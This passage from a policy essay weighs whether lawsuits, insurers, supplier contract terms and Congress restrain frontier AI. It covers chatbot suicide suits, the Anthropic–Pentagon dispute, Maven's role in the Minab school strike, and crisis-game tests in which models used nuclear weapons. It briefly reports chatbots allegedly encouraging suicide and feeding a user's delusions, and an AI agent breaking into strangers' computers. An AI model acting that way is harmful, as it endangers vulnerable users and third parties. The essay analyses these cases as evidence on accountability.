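But a final judgment may come too late to affect the models in question. Local governments in California sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies agreed to pay $305 million only in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state shows it is likely to win.

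Four advocacy groups have gone further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes the companies' own warnings of catastrophe as evidence that a court should act now. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. If the groups succeed, executives may become less willing to warn the public about their products.

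### What the chatbot cases show

Families have been suing over chatbots since 2024. In one of the first cases, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Character.AI argued that the Constitution protected its chatbot's output as speech. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*.

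Conway also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than claims about the ideas its characters expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed it. OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, most recently in cases over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

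A July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a role found that judges mostly applied existing doctrine. Few of the cases concerned frontier developers, so the study is little evidence of how courts will treat an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computers.

The Florida cases also test whether a developer owes a duty to people who never used its chatbot. OpenAI says it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In California, the estate of Suzanne Adams is suing OpenAI because her son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions about her. The son's estate has a separate federal case. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a judge let both cases continue in April, but decided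 only that they were different enough to run side by side. The question of duty matters for frontier risks because the victims of a cyberattack or a pathogen would usually have no connection to the developer.

Causation is the main dispute in the case of Adam Raine, who died at 16. His parents say ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies causing his death, and says that he broke its terms of use and had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. His parents have detailed chat logs, but no log can show what he would have done without the chatbot. A break-in by an AI agent should be easier to prove, provided the developer has kept the agent's records and must hand them over.

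Raine's case is one of 12 that California's courts have combined. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in at least four of them accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's law against aiding suicide. If a court agreed, those plaintiffs could use the violation to prove negligence without a long argument about reasonable precautions, though they would still have to prove causation.

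### What companies changed

Character.AI and OpenAI both changed their chatbots before any court had found them liable. About a year after Garcia sued Character.AI, the company stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). After the Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company added parental controls and stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s. Thubron attributes several of OpenAI's changes to the lawsuit, but says the company relaxed some mental-health restrictions a month later.

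Developers also faced pressure from California's attorney general and legislators. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta had met Altman about children's safety and said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response. California's legislators passed new chatbot laws the same year, though the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) says the lawsuits had spurred them to look into the problem. The suits probably sped up the changes, but nobody can say by how much.

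States have since also sued. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other claims, and named Altman personally (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A personal claim could get a chief executive's attention even when the company can easily afford to pay. On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

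Character.AI filed for bankruptcy two days before those eight states sued OpenAI. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and blamed legal expenses along with computing and staff costs, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology. Character.AI hopes to sell its chatbot service, which has more than 20 million monthly users, and will close it if it can't, the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026) reports. Forty states have asked the court to ensure that any buyer protects children. Lawsuits can therefore help push a small company out of business, but victims may receive little money and the product may pass to a new owner.

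### Insurers are mostly backing away

Liability could influence developers before any harm occurs if insurers inspected them and charged careless ones more. In 1896 American fire insurers founded the organisation that still drafts many of the country's fire codes.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI losses. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley are among the insurers that have asked state regulators to let them exclude these losses from business policies. By April 2026 regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Berkley's proposed wording excludes claims involving any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose cover because of an accusation alone.

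Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability filings across 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI don't have to do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to. Many older policies still cover AI because they don't mention it. The filings are therefore better evidence of what insurers fear than of how much cover has disappeared.

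CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of how American businesses use AI. That may become true for businesses such as hospitals, which could decide not to buy a diagnostic tool they can't insure. Insurance constrains developers much less. OpenAI can train and test a model whether or not its customers are insured, and insurers' exclusions for AI would hurt it mainly by reducing sales.

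Some insurers sell AI cover, and a few attach safety conditions. Munich Re pays if a system performs worse than an agreed standard, and it evaluated one mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring it. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. But Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Read literally, that exclusion would apply to every frontier model.

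Developers have little insurance for their size. CSIS cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement that year was five times as large, and the company paid it from its own funds. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns in its share-offering documents that a catastrophe may be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover.

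An insurer whose payout is capped far below the possible harm has only a weak reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its insurer would pay at most $300 million. The insurer's expected loss from that disaster is $300,000 a year, which is too little to fund a thorough inspection.

### Whether insurers would regulate frontier developers

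Insurance can make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. A company that pays for all the damage it causes will buy a $10 million monitoring system that prevents $30 million of damage. A fully insured company won't, unless its insurer requires the system or cuts the premium by more than $10 million.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can add the least for small accidents and faults that hurt customers, because companies already worry about losing those customers. They could help more with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where competition gives companies little reason to be careful and founders may be overconfident. Trout concludes that insurers could make frontier developers safer, but probably won't unless governments intervene.

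Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, from a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers. Ideally this would be a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Trout would forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives. A captive would set money aside, but no outside insurer would lose money if the developer were careless.

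Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, but says the company didn't fund the research. A practical difficulty with the proposal is that developers that guard their methods from one another would have to let a jointly owned insurer inspect them all.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. CSIS describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on making customers safer. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks. CSIS thinks AI insurers could do better with a national database of incidents and licensed outside inspectors, neither of which cyber insurers had.

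### Nuclear plants, oil tankers and hospitals

American nuclear operators already have a mutual insurer like the one Trout proposes. It covers damage to their own plants and requires them to belong to an inspection body that the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Harm to the public falls under the Price-Anderson Act, which requires operators to carry insurance and contribute to a capped shared fund. Because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also regulates operators, nobody can tell how much of their safety record is due to insurance.

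Even the value of the cap is hard to estimate. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that it saved operators about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. Anyone setting a premium for an AI catastrophe would have even less data.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which Congress passed after the Exxon Valdez spill, raised tanker owners' liability and removed the cap on it for gross negligence. Owners must also prove that they can pay before their ships use American ports. An industry body's worldwide count shows how often tankers spilled more than 700 tonnes:

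| Decade | Large spills a year, on average |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 25 |
| 1980s | 9 |
| 1990s | 8 |
| 2000s | 3 |
| 2010s | 2 |

The biggest fall in spills came before the Act, and the count includes ships that never visited the United States. The Act also required double hulls. Tsz Leung Yip and two colleagues (2011) estimated that these reduced the size of spills in tanker accidents by 62%. Liability may have helped, but the construction rule clearly contributed a lot.

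Researchers can isolate the effect of liability best in medicine, and their results conflict. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty patients couldn't sue. Hospital spending on those patients was about 5% lower, with no measurable harm to their health, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits mostly led doctors to provide unnecessary care. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found that patient safety gradually got worse in five states after they capped damages.

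Both studies compare patients or states under different rules. Researchers can't easily do the same for frontier AI, because a developer usually offers the same model across the country.

Each industry resembles a different part of the AI problem. Chatbot injuries are most like malpractice, since they happen one person at a time and causation is often unclear. Break-ins by AI agents are more like oil spills, because they hurt strangers and the developer can often afford to pay. But a spill is easier to notice and trace, since investigators can match the oil to a ship. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be most like a nuclear accident, because only a few companies could cause one and none could pay for it. But a reactor accident starts at one known site, while CSIS points out that a single faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

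### Harm that lawsuits don't reach

Victims abroad can sometimes sue. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in October, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Two other plaintiffs sued around the same time, alleging that ChatGPT caused their psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

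These plaintiffs are suing a rich company with a known address. American judges can still send a foreign case to the country where the harm happened if its courts are more convenient. An American victim of a Chinese model would have a harder time, and might win but collect nothing from a developer with no assets in the United States.

Victims who don't know what happened, like the two organisations that hadn't noticed Claude's break-ins, can't sue. Even in medicine, where patients know which hospital treated them, a study of New York hospital records from 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence made a claim. If victims of AI claimed at that rate and recovered only their losses, a developer would pay less than $2 for every $100 of harm. Compulsory incident reports would help if developers had to tell the victims as well as the government.

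The threat of damages also weakens once a disaster would cost more than the company has. A court can order a company to stop before a disaster, but someone first has to know about the danger and convince a judge.

### What would settle the dispute

The most important ruling to watch for would decide whether California can treat unsafe testing as a public nuisance. If it can, a state could act after a near miss without waiting for deaths or billions of dollars of damage. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida on 25 November to dismiss the revised shooting cases. A decision there could clarify what a developer owes to strangers. A jury verdict in the combined California cases would be the best evidence yet on causation.

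None of these rulings would show whether lawsuits make AI safer. To measure that, researchers could run the same set of risky conversations on several companies' chatbots every month. Suppose dangerous answers fell from 10% to 2% at companies that families had sued, and from 10% to 8% at similar companies they hadn't sued. The suits might then explain 6 percentage points of the improvement. The true effect could be larger, because the other companies would also be afraid of lawsuits. Researchers would also have to account for new laws and bad publicity.

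For frontier risks, the internal records that California can now demand from OpenAI would be more useful. They might show whether, before July 2026, lawyers' warnings ever led the company to delay a test, isolate it better or pay for more monitoring. If they did, liability was having some effect, though too little to prevent the attack. If lawyers warned the company only after the attack, that would be good evidence that the threat of lawsuits had not restrained OpenAI's testing.

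## Whether limits on military use hold in practice

The November talks in Geneva produced no treaty, so the limits on military AI today are the armed forces' own policies, the terms on which companies supply their models, and national law. Outsiders rarely get to see the internal military records that would show whether these limits hold. Events in early 2026 tested all three. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's model Claude. The next day the United States went to war with Iran, and Claude was still built into the US military's targeting software.

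### What Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute over those two limits.

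In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can already buy location records from data brokers, and a model could turn them into a file on each of millions of people.

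On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin found these threats hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential.

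Amodei refused. Trump then ordered the ban and gave the Defense Department six months to phase out Claude. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary running the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

The government's reasons are in a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and wrote that the company wanted a role in approving military operations. He later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

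The warning about interference was much weaker. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the department has it. It cannot see the department's prompts either. It therefore had no technical way to enforce the two limits, and it probably would not have found out if the department had broken them.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court. Lin ruled on the first challenge in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

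On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant under this law. It was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply a changed version, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

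On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

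For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude. Michael said on television on 20 November that the department does not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development. His account goes well beyond the two uses in the court record.

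The appeals court's ruling makes it expensive for a supplier to insist on limits. A company that refuses the government's terms loses the contract under Lin's reasoning, but under the appeals court's it can also lose its sales to other companies for their defence work.

### What other suppliers accepted

Most of the large developers had been loosening their military policies since 2024.

| Company | Earlier limit | What changed |
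|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A ban on "military and warfare" uses | Removed the ban in January 2024, then agreed to supply classified networks in February 2026, hours after the ban on Anthropic |
| **Google** | A 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, made after staff protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven | Dropped the pledge in February 2025 and reportedly agreed to classified use in April 2026 |
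| **Meta** | A ban on military use of its Llama models | Made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
| **xAI** | No well-known ban on military work | Reportedly accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems in February 2026 |

OpenAI says its agreement keeps limits much like Anthropic's. By its published account, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require anyone to approve each target and which the department can rewrite. OpenAI said it also had technical safeguards, including running its models only in the cloud and involving its own cleared staff. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was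 writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place.

The Information reported that Google's contract says its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. The contract also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If the report is accurate, the contract states Google's preferences but gives it little power to enforce them.

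A supplier has enforced its terms against an army at least once. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had exposed the practice, and the Guardian's sources said the unit had already moved its data elsewhere.

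### Who should set the limits

Hegseth says that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions, which belong to an elected president and the people he appoints. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Aircraft makers, by comparison, don't choose what their planes bomb. If one supplier can rule out autonomous weapons, another could refuse to help an ally its founder dislikes, and soldiers could find mid-battle that their software won't do what they need.

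Aircraft makers publish the speeds and loads at which their planes become unsafe, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a similar warning about the safe limits of its product. A supplier can also decline to sell, as long as the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei offered to help his department switch to one of them. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries supported Anthropic in court, as did some OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

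The government is right that private companies are a poor choice to set the rules of war. But an "all lawful uses" standard limits the military only as much as the law does, and no American statute forbids a fully autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the department wanted neither of the uses Anthropic had refused, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD. If so, a ban on both would have barely constrained the department. Congress is the elected body best placed to write one.

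### Maven and the school in Minab

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar signals and intercepted messages on one screen. It can rank targets and suggest which unit should strike each one, and with what weapon. The military added Claude to Maven in late 2024, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest.

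American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. One was the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab.

A missile strike on 28 February destroyed the school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Other counts put the death toll as high as 175. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime.

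*Pentagon Report* (The Intercept, 2026) cites two unnamed officials who said the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the deadly school strike in Iran. In March, unnamed officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a similar account from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The site had probably been on an American target list for years, and nobody had recorded that it had become a school. An analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.

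In September, Bloomberg's sources gave AI more of the blame. They said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven, which took in the outdated entry and recommended the site as a target for the first day. Erfan (2026) adds in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that the investigators blamed staffing cuts too. His headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI for the strike.

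Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

No official finding is public. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been almost complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the November elections. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the report was still unpublished.

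The two groups of officials mostly differ in emphasis. People let the target list go out of date, software passed the mistake on, and other people approved the result. Still, only the full report could show whether anyone would have caught the mistake without Maven.

Maven was also outside the most debated limits. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare, but they probably allowed the use of Claude in Maven because officers approved these strikes. Anthropic, the strictest of the large suppliers, therefore had no rule against the use of AI most closely linked to the war's worst known targeting error.

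### How long a reviewer has

The military has not said how many people checked the targets, so the time they had can only be estimated. The White House counted 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. If two people separately checked every target, working around the clock and finishing each day's list in one day, each would have had about four minutes per target.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per check on the first day (1,000 targets) | Time per check on an average day (342 targets) |
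|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 7 hours |

Albergotti's sources say reviewers look at planned targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers had the full 48 hours for the opening list, the first-day figures would double.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that one American army corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in the corps did work that had taken some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people shared the 1,000 decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

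A few minutes checking other sources might have been enough to save the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, and newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. More time alone would not necessarily have helped, because a reviewer looking only at an old picture of a naval base could still have approved the target.

Faster strikes make an outdated target list more dangerous. If 1 in 1,000 entries is a civilian site, 13,000 strikes would hit about 13 of them without review. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors would let through one or two, and reviewers who catch half would let through six or seven. If an army strikes ten times as many targets, its reviewers have to cut the share of errors they miss to a tenth to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

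### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both armies towards autonomy. A pilot flying an attack drone by radio often loses the video feed in the last few hundred metres, so engineers have added software that keeps the drone on a target after the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that this raises the hit rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% cuts the average number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven to between one and two.

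Neither army is likely to give up software that brings gains like these. In 2025 Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. But a person usually still picks the target, and Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield. One practical reason is that cheap drones still struggle to tell a friendly vehicle from an enemy one.

Humans still mostly make the decision to strike in Ukraine, but the technology's weaknesses explain this at least as well as any rule does. Human control may not last as recognition software improves. Jamming doesn't always force militaries to hand control to software, because both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which nobody can jam. The fibre keeps the pilot in control until impact, but it adds weight and shortens range.

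A pilot can also choose the wrong target. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab school strike.

### Experiments on oversight and escalation

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people defer to machines even when the machines' advice is random. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people. Each participant briefly saw pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire a missile at one of them. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

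The participants were students and online volunteers who had only seconds to look, so trained officers who can consult maps and lawyers might do much better. But an officer who knows that Maven is usually right has a better reason to defer to it than the participants had to defer to the robot, which makes Maven's rare mistakes harder to catch.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender or make a real concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

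These results don't show that the models are more warlike than people, because Payne had no human players for comparison and no lives were at stake in the games. A model told to win a contest may also treat nuclear weapons as just another move. Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts and found that some models recommended escalation much more often than others. Because models differ and all of these are now old, an army that wanted a model's advice in a crisis would have to test that particular model, including under time pressure.

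### What Congress has required

Congress mostly deals with military AI in its yearly defence authorisation acts. So far it has asked for information more often than it has set limits. The 2025 act requires yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the defence department approves and deploys. The 2026 act requires the department to tell Congress when it waives the reviews in Directive 3000.09. These requirements help Congress notice policy changes but don't prevent them.

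An earlier act created a centre to help the military avoid harming civilians. In 2025 Hegseth's department cut the staff who did this work, and officials told Bloomberg that such cuts contributed to the Minab strike. A law requiring an office is evidently weak protection if the department can leave that office understaffed.

In October, negotiators were still reconciling the House and Senate versions of the next defence act. Both would require the release of the Minab report. The House provision, from Representative Sara Jacobs, gives the Pentagon 30 days to release the report after it is complete. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, so it could put off the release by not finishing the report, which would be harder to do if the act set a fixed date.

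Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would forbid the department to use AI to kill without human authorisation, to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to launch a nuclear weapon. The first two limits are roughly those Anthropic wanted in its contract, but an elected legislature would set them. The bill would not have changed much at Minab, where people authorised the strike.

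### How to tell whether a limit is holding

The military could publish how many of Maven's proposed targets human reviewers reject, and why. A rejection rate close to zero would be worrying, but it could also mean that the software was very good. A better test would be to plant 100 schools and hospitals, labelled as military sites, in the target list for an exercise. Half the reviewers would see Maven's recommendations and half would not. If the reviewers who saw the recommendations missed many more of the planted sites, human approval would be offering less protection than the Pentagon assumes.

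Enforcing contract terms requires someone who can see how the military uses the model. Suppliers can't, but the Defense Department's inspector general has the clearances to sample the logs and could report the number of breaches to Congress. The most convincing evidence that limits hold would be a case in which commanders wanted a prohibited use, had the software to do it and held back because of the rule. No such case involving an American supplier is public.

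## Whether one restraint can make up for another

Courts usually act late, companies can overrule evaluators, and suppliers can't see how armies use their models. Few supporters of any one restraint think it would be enough, but many argue that several weak restraints add up to a strong one.

Suppose four restraints each stop half of all dangerous releases. If they fail independently, one dangerous release in 16, or about 6%, gets past all four. The restraints also work at different times. An evaluator can find a fault before release, and fear of lawsuits can make a company look for faults that no evaluator thought to test for.

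Critics reply that the restraints tend to fail together. Suppose all four depend on the developer noticing a danger and disclosing it, which happens in 60% of cases, and each restraint then works five times in six. Each still stops half of all dangerous releases, as before, but about 40% now get past all four, and a fifth restraint of the same kind would hardly help. If the developer noticed and disclosed 90% of dangers, only about 10% of dangerous releases would get past all four.

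The critics' version is closer to how American law works today. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which officials then check. The restraints also all lack penalties. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry can police itself. He adds in his newsletter that bank examiners, to whom Amodei compares METR, are effective only because serious government penalties back them up.

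The experts are also a small group. Among the contributors and advisers to *Trust but Verify*, one now works for the California office that receives incident reports, one for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they can lead companies and regulators to overlook the same problems.

### How the restraints help each other

In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Like most tugs at the time, they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. A federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable in 1932, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight.

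A published standard can show a court which precautions were available, and an audit can show that the company knew it lacked one of them. This partly answers Weil's worry that courts will excuse whatever the whole industry does. But a judge can estimate the cost of a familiar device, such as a radio, much more easily than that of an experimental AI safeguard.

A company's own safety framework can also be evidence of what it thought reasonable. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its usual safety policy. If the two differed, a victim's lawyer would rely on the stricter one, and the company would probably reply that only the less strict one was a legal commitment.

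Incident reports help regulators more than victims. California exempts them from its public-records law, so a victim can't use that law to get a copy. A victim can demand the company's own records after suing, but needs enough evidence to start the case.

Insurers can make audits a condition of cover, which can be powerful if companies can't operate without insurance. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload and Iran's exports plummeted. Frontier developers face no similar requirement to carry insurance. CSIS also says insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether promised controls exist. Licensed auditors could tell them, and cheaper insurance would then give companies a reason to pay for audits.

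Restraints that rely on each other can weaken each other. Illinois will let developers pay their own auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects that only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit will discourage companies from hiring lenient auditors. But a lenient audit would help the company defend itself in that lawsuit.

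### Obeying the rules as a defence

American courts generally treat obeying a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. Congress can give companies stronger protection, as it did for medical devices. In 2008, the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over a balloon catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's artery, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter and the law on devices bars states from adding their own requirements. The law on drugs had no such clause, and a year later the court let Diana Levine keep $6.7 million in damages from the maker of an approved drug that had caused her to lose an arm.

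If Congress made AI developers get approval before releasing a model, one sentence in the law about state requirements could decide whether victims could still sue. Amodei writes that regulation "should not be a substitute for, and should not weaken, existing tort liability", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would pay, in proportion to their fault, for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed an AI law. This would preserve negligence claims but not add the strict liability that Weil wants.

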